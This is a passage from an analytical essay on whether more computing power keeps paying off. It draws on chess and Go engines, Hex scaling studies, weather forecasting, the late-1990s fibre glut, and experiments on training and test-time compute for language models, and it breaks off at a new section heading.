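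Weaker engines still benefit a great deal from more search. Alsakka (2026), in *Efficient Thinking*, tested a small neural network with 3.45 million weights. Adding a search of 800 simulated lines per move raised its rating by 286 points, and each further doubling added about 55 points, with no sign of levelling off by 12,800 lines. Doubling the network's size made no measurable difference, while eight times as much training data added about 90 points. These ratings have wide margins of error, but the improvement from more search was much larger than the noise.

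### AlphaZero and the compute used in training

Deep Blue used its compute during the game, while AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, used most of its compute beforehand, in training. It started with a randomly initialised neural network and the rules of the game, and played against itself. For each position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. Monte Carlo tree search then explored the promising moves more deeply, and the network learned to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games. The improved network then guided better searches in later games.

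DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate AlphaZero's training games and 64 newer ones to train its network. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the 2016 championship version of the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training. After its full training, it won 28 games of a 100-game match, drew 72 and lost none, at one minute per move. It searched about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, but each evaluation required far more arithmetic. The same method worked for Go and the Japanese game shogi. In Go, AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, and according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

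Training also made small computers better at Go. One reply to Christiano's post gives the example of KataGo, which plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search. Older Go engines could not reach that level even on large clusters.

Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open engine based on AlphaZero's method, which became one of Stockfish's main rivals. Stockfish beat it in the finals of seasons 23, 24 and 25 of the leading engine championship, the last by 52 to 48, according to *Stockfish (chess)*. Stockfish's developers now train its network on more than 100 billion positions that Leela has evaluated.

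Training a strong engine has become cheap. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained one from scratch in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards for $43.20 in rental costs, excluding the cost of developing the method. The engine's rating was 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move and 3,251 with 100,000. The gains shrank as searches increased, from 469 points between 100 and 1,000 searches to 137 between 10,000 and 100,000. Further training brought little improvement, and Braun expects that matching full-strength Stockfish 13, which is still about 400 points stronger, would require changing the method.

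Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training compute and test-time compute substitute for each other. Jones used Hex, a game in which players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, because its board size is easy to vary and it is easy to program for fast play on graphics chips. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models and compared 2,800 snapshots of them. The reference for the ratings was an existing program that played perfectly on boards up to nine cells wide. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the games.

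On the largest board, ten times as much training allowed a model to reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search during play. More training can therefore reduce total compute when a model will play many games, because the developer trains it once and it needs less search on every move. The same reasoning applies to any AI model with many users, so more training can reduce the compute needed to run the model for a given amount of work.

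On each Hex board, Jones's curves quickly reached perfect play, where more compute could add nothing. But the minimum compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board became one cell wider, so perfect play on a board nine cells wide would take about 2,400 times as much compute as on one five cells wide.

### Saturation, and where the compute went

Chess engines show that demand for computing power can run out while performance is still improving. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. Stockfish is free, and its developers say it is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. A club player who wants an opponent or help finding mistakes in a game has no reason to rent more computing power. Alsakka argues that for applications serving people, it is efficient to stop adding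 compute once they match the best humans, because more compute no longer matters after that.

The computing power needed to play chess at a given level has also fallen sharply. Beating Kasparov in 1997 took a supercomputer, but a home computer from that year would have been enough with software written two decades later. If people had only wanted a machine that could beat the world champion, progress in chess software would have left more and more computers idle.

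After that, people found other uses for computers in chess. Engine testing is the clearest case, and it needs more compute as engines approach the ceiling. According to *Useful data*, making Stockfish 1% faster adds about 1.4 Elo points in one-minute games, or 0.2 percentage points of expected score. If half of the games are draws, testers need about 120,000 games for that difference to be twice the standard error. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many. The comparison of Stockfish 14 and 17 alone used more than a million games.

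Self-play training is another new use. Braun's modest project simulated about 100 billion lines of play. Analysis for human players has also grown. Lichess, a free chess website, has a public database of Stockfish's evaluations of 395 million positions, which Alsakka used for training. Hardly anyone could have used analysis on this scale when strong engines needed special machines.

It is less clear that these new uses would pay for a large expansion of computing capacity. Stockfish's developers ask volunteers to donate hours or days of processor time, so the project gets much of its testing capacity for free. The volunteers may value the results, but lending idle machines doesn't show that they would buy new ones. Testing and self-play, like AI labs' research, are worth their cost only if users value the improvement, and chess engines are already stronger than most users need.

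### Which uses of AI resemble chess

Chess has fixed rules, a single objective and a best possible result, and many uses of AI are similar. For example, a company that extracts totals from invoices gains nothing from more compute once the totals are right, and it can switch to a cheaper model as soon as one is accurate enough. The same is roughly true of transcribing a clear recording or sorting routine emails. Compute per task will probably fall in these uses, so the total compute they use can grow only if the number of tasks rises enough to more than offset that fall.

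Fogelson and colleagues analyse this difference mathematically. When a measure of performance has an upper limit, such as the share of games won, a user with a fixed budget eventually nearly matches one whose spending keeps growing, because both benefit from cheaper hardware and better methods. When the measure has no limit and rises fast enough with compute, the gap persists. The choice of measure can therefore reverse the conclusion. In their example, a software engineer who checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct will notice less and less difference between models, while one who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep benefiting from larger models.

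How much chess engines gain from more computing power depends on the measure. The share of games they win against humans, which is what most buyers care about, reached its limit long ago. But in a study of computing power across several fields, Thompson, Ge and Manso found that the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs rose steadily with each multiplication of computing power.

Some buyers care only about being ahead of a rival. An engine championship rewards the stronger program however small its advantage, which is a reason to run Stockfish on machines that search over 500 million positions a second. Financial trading, litigation and cyber defence are partly like this. Fogelson and colleagues point out that when rewards depend on rank, they can always go to whoever has the most compute, even if performance is close to its limit. Such competition could provide valuable uses for a great deal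 of capacity, if value means value to the buyer. The benefit to society may be much smaller, because one side's gain is partly the other's loss.

Research and much of commerce differ from chess because solving one problem usually raises others. After finding a molecule that binds to a target, a chemist wants one that is also safe, and then one that is also easy to manufacture. Inverted Passion's *Why frontier labs are scaling-pilled* uses this contrast to argue that chess engines can stay small because chess is a closed world, while an open world always has more patterns to discover. Jones's Hex boards illustrate the argument on a small scale, since each larger board needed several times as much compute as the one before.

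This argument shows that there will always be problems to use compute on, but not that solving them will be worth the cost. Chess, too, has a practically endless supply of unanalysed positions, which people leave alone because the answers have little value to anyone. For more compute to be worthwhile in research and commerce, the value of solving new problems must keep up with the compute needed to solve them, and the record of games cannot establish that it will.

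Another objection is that chess is unrepresentative. One reader of Christiano's post argued that people study chess because its progress has been unusually slow, steady and easy to measure, whereas other fields have had sudden breakthroughs. Christiano acknowledged that chess isn't the most relevant domain for future AI, but valued its long history and consistent measure of performance. Chess is therefore more useful for showing that returns can fade than for predicting when they will fade in other fields.

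More compute is also unusually useful in chess because an engine can determine who has won from the rules with very little computation. It can therefore play millions of games and learn from all of them without a laboratory or a human judge. Computer programs with good automatic tests, and mathematical proofs that a computer can check, are nearly as easy to verify. A new drug or a business strategy takes longer to verify because someone has to wait for patients or customers to respond. The central question, according to Inverted Passion, is whether there are valuable domains that resist verification. In such domains, more compute can generate many more candidate answers, but the wait for results limits how quickly anyone can find out which are right.

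## What happened in weather forecasting, scientific computing and optical fibre

Weather forecasters, biologists and oil companies have also bought ever larger computers for decades, for work with a clearer economic value than board games. AI models now produce many weather forecasts with a small fraction of the computation previously needed. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed.

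### Fields that kept using more

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiles records of computing power and performance in chess, Go and three commercially important fields. For each field, it fits a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power. If every observation lay on the line, computing power would explain 100% of the variation in performance.

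| Field | Growth in computing power per year | Gain from ten times as much | Variation explained | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature forecasts (US weather agency, NOAA) | 51% | Error lower by about 0.3°F | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 145% | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 70% | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

Weather forecasting has the longest record of the three. A conventional forecasting model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between the cells. Doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. Forecasters also run the model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions to see how uncertain the forecast is. NOAA's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Its average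 error in predicting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. The error fell by a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing power, so this improvement took more than eight tenfold increases.

Ten times as much computing power reduced the three-day forecast error by only about 8%, so steady gains needed exponential growth in computing power. Thompson and colleagues conclude that such progress becomes hard to afford once computing power stops getting cheaper.

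The share of variation explained overstates what compute achieved alone. Satellites, measurements and mathematical methods improved during the same decades, and a regression on two rising series attributes much of the effect of those improvements to compute. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures include the new algorithms needed to use bigger computers. Their case for causation depends mainly on engineering tests. For example, before buying a faster machine, NOAA can give its existing one two hours for a calculation that normally has to finish in one, and check whether the forecast improves.

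Much of the growth probably came from cheaper hardware. The study lacked good cost data for weather computers, but it estimates that the amount of chess computing a dollar could buy grew by about 48% a year. If the same was true of weather computing, NOAA could have achieved nearly all of its 51% annual growth in computing power on a flat budget.

Oil companies had a strong reason to spend more on computing. Computers turn the echoes of shock waves into maps of the rock underground, and three-dimensional maps raise the chance of a successful well from about a third to 70%. An offshore well costs about $650 million on average. If those success rates apply offshore, companies with three-dimensional maps drill over one and a half fewer wells for each one that finds oil, which saves about $1 billion.

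The regression for BP is less convincing than this simple calculation. It implies that BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year with constant computing power, because the easiest sites had gone, and that BP's actual growth in computing power would have added back only about 10 points a year. The net fall of about 4 points a year would add up to some 80 points over two decades, which is hardly possible. Thompson and colleagues had also planned to analyse ExxonMobil, Total and Chevron, but found their data too sparse or unreliable.

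The protein result is even weaker. Only five of about 200 papers from a regular competition in predicting protein structures gave enough information to estimate the compute used. The five include two versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which introduced new methods as well as using more compute, and five observations are too few to separate the two effects. This use of compute may also be close to saturation. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon write in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* that many people now consider predicting a protein's structure from its sequence a solved problem.

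Climate models have shown steadier returns from added compute. In *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026) compared 159 models built since the 1990s with climate observations. Their measure of error fell by 13.5% with each doubling of estimated compute. At that rate, halving the latest generation's error would take 28 times as much compute. Progress varied widely between variables, with the error for surface air temperature falling 2.7-fold and the error for rainfall falling by only 7%. They estimated compute from each model's resolution and could not separate the effect of more compute from that of better science.

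Scientific users could do more with more compute, but their budgets are small by the standards of the AI industry. *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* (Helenius, 2026) reports a €387.8 million contract for a new European supercomputer. Anthropic spends about twenty times as much on computing in three months. Dongarra and colleagues describe scientific computing as a niche that has to use hardware designed for the much larger AI market.

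### Forecasts for a thousandth of the energy

Learned weather models forecast with a neural network instead of solving the equations of physics. Developers train the network on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours later. To forecast further ahead, they feed each prediction back in as the next input. Training the network takes a lot of computation, but running it to make a forecast takes very little.

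AI weather models are now in daily use. NOAA introduced its own in December 2025. A 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the agency's physics model, according to Carrier Management (2026). NOAA also runs an AI ensemble, a set of forecasts from varied starting conditions. It uses 9% of the physics ensemble's resources and remains useful for 18 to 24 hours longer, according to Unofficial Networks (2025).

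The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a 51-member AI ensemble in July 2025. According to ECMWF (2025), it is more than ten times as fast as the physics-based ensemble, uses about a thousandth of the energy, and improves accuracy by up to 20%.

Part of that saving comes from producing less detail. The AI ensemble uses a 31-kilometre grid and the physics ensemble a 9-kilometre one. By the rule that doubling the resolution takes eight times the computation, the coarser grid alone would cut the computation for a physics forecast by a factor of about 40. The new method accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 25. A user who needs an accurate temperature rather than a detailed map still benefits from the whole saving.

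These comparisons also leave out training, which accounts for most of the energy a learned model uses. Colfescu and colleagues estimate that training GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, took about 2,900 kilowatt-hours, while a five-day forecast takes about 0.0011 kilowatt-hours. Four forecasts a day for a year would add less than two kilowatt-hours. They also cite an estimate that several learned models, with training included, use between 1/21 and 1/1,273 as much energy over a year as a physics model. The range is wide partly because there are no published measurements of the energy used to run forecasts for any of the weather systems they examined.

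AI forecasts, which take less computing, are as good as physics-based ones for some purposes but not others. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared ECMWF's AI and physics ensembles with wind measurements from 9,246 stations over five months. The physics ensemble was substantially better at every forecast length. Statistical corrections based on past errors removed much of the difference, and what remained was significant mostly for the first few days. The physics model also predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind more accurately than three leading AI models, according to research described by Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*. For forecasts two to six weeks ahead, an experimental AI model matches the physics ensemble, according to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026).

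Weather forecasting still needs supercomputers despite these savings. Physics models still combine satellite and ground observations into the starting conditions for ECMWF's operational AI forecasts, and they produced much of the historical record on which the AI models trained. ECMWF (2026) says it still invests in its own supercomputer partly to run physics forecasts, develop new models and deliver on a strict schedule. This work might shrink too, because the centre is testing a system that makes forecasts directly from observations (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

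Reducing the compute needed for forecasts has also created new uses. Malawi's weather service is testing AI models on machines similar to desktop computers, according to ECMWF's *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026). These forecasts could be very valuable in a country where farming employs 80% of the workforce, but they need hardly any compute.

Larger ensembles could use more energy, but the benefit of adding members soon becomes small. ECMWF's AI ensemble would need about 51,000 members instead of 51 to consume as much energy as the physics ensemble. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, 51 independent forecasts estimate that chance with a standard error of about four percentage points. With 51,000 forecasts, the standard error would be 0.13 points. Few users would notice the improvement, and errors shared by the models would matter far more than the remaining sampling error. A Jevons effect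 strong enough to cancel the energy saving therefore looks unlikely for routine forecasts.

### The fibre glut

In the late 1990s, network companies built capacity to match a rate of internet traffic growth that had already ended. A 1998 US Department of Commerce report put the doubling time at 100 days. In a message to the NANOG mailing list for network operators, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko traced the figure to UUNET, a large internet carrier. UUNET's similar claims from 1998 to 2000 seem to have described the capacity of its network rather than its traffic.

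Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, used simple arithmetic to rule out the claim that traffic was doubling every three months. Traffic growing at that rate increases 16-fold in a year and nearly 17-million-fold in six. If it had grown that fast from the reliable figures for 1994, every internet user in the world would have had to use about 1.5 million bits a second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most users had modems that carried no more than 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

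Yet the claim had once been true. Odlyzko estimates in *Internet growth myths* that traffic on the main US networks rose from 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996, roughly a hundredfold in two years. Traffic then went back to doubling about once a year, reaching 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Executives and officials kept quoting the old rate. In 2000 the head of Level 3, which was building a large fibre network, cited it as proof that fibre supply could not keep up with demand.

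Adding capacity did little to speed up the growth of traffic. On the link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States, capacity grew by 165% a year between 1996 and early 2001, while traffic grew by 88%. Over the whole period, capacity rose about a hundredfold and traffic about twentyfold, so the share of capacity in use fell by about four fifths. When the network tripled the link's capacity in December 1998, traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual growth rate.

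Some of the unused capacity had value, so low utilisation does not prove waste. Odlyzko points out that people bought fast computers, which sat idle more than 99% of the time, because they wanted quick responses when they used them. Companies bought network links with spare capacity for the same reason. However, there is a limit to what customers will pay for speed.

The companies that built the fibre networks lost heavily. Odlyzko put spending on unnecessary networks at $150 billion in America and $50 billion elsewhere, in a statement quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003). Global Crossing and WorldCom, UUNET's owner, both went bankrupt in 2002, though WorldCom had also falsified its accounts. Prices for transatlantic capacity were already falling rapidly by 2001, which hurt the owners but made it cheaper to send data.

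Odlyzko expected the market to take a long time to absorb the glut. Companies claimed that traffic was doubling four times a year, but it was actually doubling once a year. A network built for two years of the claimed growth would therefore take eight years to fill. Cheaper fibre could not speed this up much, because slow connections to homes and offices had become the bottleneck.

### Idle fibre and idle chips

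A glut of AI chips would differ from the glut of fibre because chips lose their value much faster. An unused fibre needs almost no power or maintenance, and its owner can later raise its capacity by attaching better equipment at each end. A fixed amount of bandwidth, however, did lose value quickly. Companies sold capacity on undersea cables under 25-year contracts, but Odlyzko argued at the time that such a contract was useful for only about three years, because a growing customer would then need nearly ten times as much capacity.

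Chips cannot improve in this way. Dongarra and colleagues compare three generations of Nvidia chips, from the Hopper design of 2022 to Vera Rubin in 2026. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which AI models use, rose about fourfold, and memory speed rose 4.6-fold. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, a chip left unused for four years loses about 65% of its replacement value. Investors who misjudged demand by four years would therefore lose most of the value of their chips, whereas fibre investors who made the same mistake still owned a useful asset.

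An old chip also takes up space and power that a newer one might use better. If power is scarce, it can make sense to replace the old chip even if its rental income still covers its running costs.

Owners of AI chips have some protection against losses because they can resell the chips for use in another building or country, whereas fibre is useful only along its route. But the price of a used chip depends on the rent it can earn, which falls in a glut, just when owners most need to sell. Scientific users might want some of the older chips, because simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic. Hopper's peak speed for it is twice that of the newer Vera Rubin, because designers have given priority to AI.

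The building and the connection to the electricity grid are the longest-lasting parts of an AI data centre. Dongarra and colleagues note that expanding power supplies often takes much longer than building a data centre. If demand arrived late, a site with a large power connection could still be valuable to someone who filled it with new chips. The site would resemble unused fibre in that respect, but only part of the original investment would keep its value.

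### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

Weather forecasting absorbed new computing capacity far more slowly than AI would have to. At NOAA's average growth rate, computing power took more than five years to rise tenfold, while AI capacity that triples each year takes about two. Most of AI's growth has to come from higher spending, whereas cheaper hardware could have covered nearly all of NOAA's. Forecasters kept finding uses for more compute for 60 years, even though each tenfold increase brought only a small gain, but this does not establish that buyers will pay for such gains when their bills more than double every year.

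Learned weather models are a closer guide to AI tasks where the question stays the same and there are many past answers to learn from. For example, an insurer could train a small model on a large model's decisions and use far less compute per claim, but it would not have many more claims to process. When computation gets cheaper, forecasters have less scope than researchers or programmers to take on harder problems, because the atmosphere is chaotic and most of the information in its starting state is lost after about two weeks.

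Demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, the same rate as US internet traffic in 1995 and 1996. The evidence for the growth in tokens is better, because AI companies and marketplaces count the tokens they process, while the claims about internet traffic were not based on hard data. But even with accurate counts of past growth, a network company in 1996 could not have told from them that traffic was about to slow to doubling each year. If demand for AI at a fixed price also slowed to doubling each year while capacity grew 3.4-fold, and the price elasticity were one, the price of compute would fall by 41% in a year, much faster than the cost of hardware is falling.

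## Experiments on what extra compute buys

Future growth in demand for tokens depends partly on how much buyers gain from using more compute on the work they already do. Researchers can measure this gain by holding a task fixed and varying the compute used to train the model or to run it. Market data can't isolate the gain because prices, models and products change at the same time.

### Training and prediction error

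Training usually begins with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the average of −ln *q* over all the tokens predicted, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 to about 1 in 20.

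Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law with compute, model size and the amount of data, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, writes the law as

*L(C) = L_∞ + A · C^(−α)*

where *C* is compute, *A* is a constant and the exponent *α* determines how fast the loss falls. *L_∞* is a floor that no amount of compute can remove, since nobody could predict every word of a text. The law is regular enough to be useful for planning. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

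The same paper's survey of earlier work found that nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 if they leave out the floor. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that halving the loss therefore takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, by a factor of about three a year in the estimate Ord cites, but they reduce it by the same factor at every level of quality, so the next improvement still takes vastly more compute than the last.

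How bad this is depends on the measure. In the chart Ord discusses, a millionfold increase in compute halved the loss, from 6 to 3, but it also raised the typical probability assigned to the right token twentyfold. Some of the loss is also unavoidable. If that floor is 1.7, a fall from 2.0 to 1.9 cuts the total loss by 5% but the avoidable part by a third.

Users care about what a model can do, and small falls in loss have brought large gains in ability. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. If loss falls with compute raised to the power of 0.05, each step would have lowered it by only 19%, yet users could easily see the difference. Ord accepts this and notes that financial returns might grow quickly enough with quality to justify the rising cost.

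Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer an explanation. Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and that any mistake ruins the result. The longest task it can complete with a success rate of *s* then has

*H = ln s ÷ ln p*

steps. For a success rate of 50%, a model that is 99% accurate per step can manage 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can manage 693. Less than one percentage point of accuracy makes the difference.

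Sinha and colleagues tested how many steps models could complete in a single response by giving them a list of words with numbers attached and asking them to keep a running total as words came up. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, could not complete four steps. R1, a version of it that reasons before answering, completed over 100, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100. Models without written reasoning made more mistakes per step when the text they were working from included their earlier mistakes.

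The formula alone is not enough to rebut Ord's argument. When errors are rare, *H* is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so if that error rate fell as slowly as the loss, doubling the length of a task would still take a million times the compute. But task lengths have grown much faster than this would predict. Sinha and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the length of software tasks leading models complete half the time was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. Ord puts the growth in effective training compute, including better algorithms, at about 12-fold a year. Together these figures imply that task length grows as compute raised to a power of about 0.5, ten times the exponent for loss. Some of the growth in task length must have come from other causes, such as longer reasoning, so 0.5 is probably too high for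 training alone.

### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. In October 2025 Ord argued that this stage makes poor use of compute. OpenAI's published charts for o1, its first reasoning model, showed that letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised its accuracy on a mathematics contest from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

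Ord attributed this to sparse feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens before receiving feedback on whether its answer was right, so it gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per calculation as in pretraining. The early gains still required little extra compute, because reinforcement learning began at around 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and a tenfold increase from there adds only 9% to the total. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that the gains available for little extra compute were nearly over and that progress would depend increasingly on using more compute each time a model runs.

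This argument relies on a few published charts, which mostly cover one kind of mathematics problem and sometimes have no numbers on the compute axis. Models have also kept improving quickly. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the length of security tasks that leading models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI fixed the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task, so larger budgets cannot explain the gain. It is unclear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because labs rarely publish how they divide their training compute.

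Such methods may work particularly well in mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling* (2026) examined about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and estimated the best score models could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, this limit stayed nearly the same for later models. In mathematical reasoning it kept rising, which suggests that developers found ways to get more from the same pretraining.

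### Repeated attempts and cheap checks

With more test-time compute, a model that reasons for longer has room to notice a mistake and change its approach, and a team of agents can review each other's results. Repeated attempts are the easiest to analyse. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

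*1 − (1 − p)^k*

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so it can solve most such problems. Another 100 attempts would raise the chance to about 87%, so each extra attempt adds less.

However, this is the chance that at least one attempt is right, and someone still has to find that attempt. Choosing one of the 100 at random would succeed only 1% of the time. If a check always identifies a right answer, the average cost of a success is (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) ÷ *p*. If an attempt costs $1 and an automatic test costs one cent, a success costs $101 on average. If each check instead takes $100 of an expert's time, a success costs $10,100 on average, and making the compute free would save only about 1% of that.

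The check also has to be accurate. When only one attempt in 100 is right, a check that accepts 1% of wrong attempts will pass about as many wrong attempts as right ones. A proof checker very rarely accepts a wrong proof, but a program's tests may miss a bug.

Models can judge their own attempts, but often not well enough to get the full benefit of making more of them. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models on searching, coding, reasoning and using software tools. Making four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt by about half. When the models had to pick an answer, by judging each attempt, comparing pairs or taking a majority vote, the share they got right was consistently below that higher level. Their results sometimes got worse with more attempts. GPT-5, used as an outside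 judge, generally chose less well than the models themselves. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose better.

Repeated attempts also help less when errors are correlated. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance of solving the others. Its average success rate is 1%, as before, but 100 attempts at each problem would solve only 43% of them, instead of 63%.

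*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Repeated attempts helped less than they would have if each model's errors were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single attempt. Given four attempts, it got at least one right answer on 97.9% of questions, though with independent errors it would almost always have done so. The much weaker GPT-6 Luna went from 74.8% to 85.4%, when independent errors would have taken it to 99.6%. Switching models may not help either, since different models often failed the same question. On one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version while mostly solving three close variants.

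Feedback during the work can help more than choosing between finished attempts. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard programming tasks. When the budget rose from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, the success rate stayed at about 80% for independent attempts but rose from 58% to 93% for an agent that revised its work after feedback. With 20,000 tokens, that agent reached almost 100%. Adding a second agent as a reviewer did not improve the success rate.

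### Success plotted against budget

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at AISI measured how far such gains continue. They gave models far larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. On the five benchmarks in the table, they ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 ten times on each task. In half of those runs, they told the model whether each answer was right.

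| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (percentage points) | Still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some models |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer models |
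| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two models |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because the benchmarks' usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens and gained almost nothing from a budget 600 times as large. The mathematics figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

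These scores apply only where someone can recognise a right answer. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks.

Telling the model whether it was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting raised the score by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without. Without feedback, models often stopped producing new answers before they had used all their tokens. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, more than 90% of such runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

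The best way to divide a budget also depended on the task. With the same total number of tokens, ten short runs on Humanity's Last Exam found the right answer 61% of the time, compared with 42% for one long run. On FrontierMath, ten short runs scored 65% and one long run 63%, and three of the newest models did better with one long run. FrontierMath problems needed millions of tokens, and a short run is useful only if it is long enough to reach an answer.

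Gains from extra compute lasted longest on security tasks. Success on these tasks is often easy to check, because an agent that breaks into a system finds a hidden string of text that proves it. All ten models AISI tested on such tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks required more than 10 million tokens. A run with the full 50-million-token budget cost about $10 on average and at most $60. On simulated attacks with up to 32 steps, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

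When each doubling of spending brings the same gain, returns also diminish steeply, because each new gain costs as much as all the spending before it. AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that the cost per success on difficult tasks first falls as the budget grows, because very short runs hardly ever succeed. The cost later rises because more of the spending goes to runs that have already made a fatal mistake.

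But part of this pattern comes from the mix of tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for security and software tasks rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a larger budget lets agents complete longer tasks. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of security task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. The budget grew 20-fold and the task length sevenfold, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work nearly tripled. Returns are therefore diminishing, but much less steeply than they appear to be when measured by success rates.

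Researchers disagree about how soon agents' performance plateaus as spending increases. In a METR note (2026), one author judged that agents' returns to extra spending flatten sooner than people's on most tasks today. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found a plateau for models from every release period it examined. But in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, joelbkr reports that he expected performance curves to flatten on METR's machine-learning research tasks and found, with more data, that they did not.

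Better training can raise the plateau. In MIRI's data, models trained with more compute scored higher at any level of inference compute, and a model trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same score. For Jones's Hex programs, the figure was about 15 times.

### Where more compute does not help

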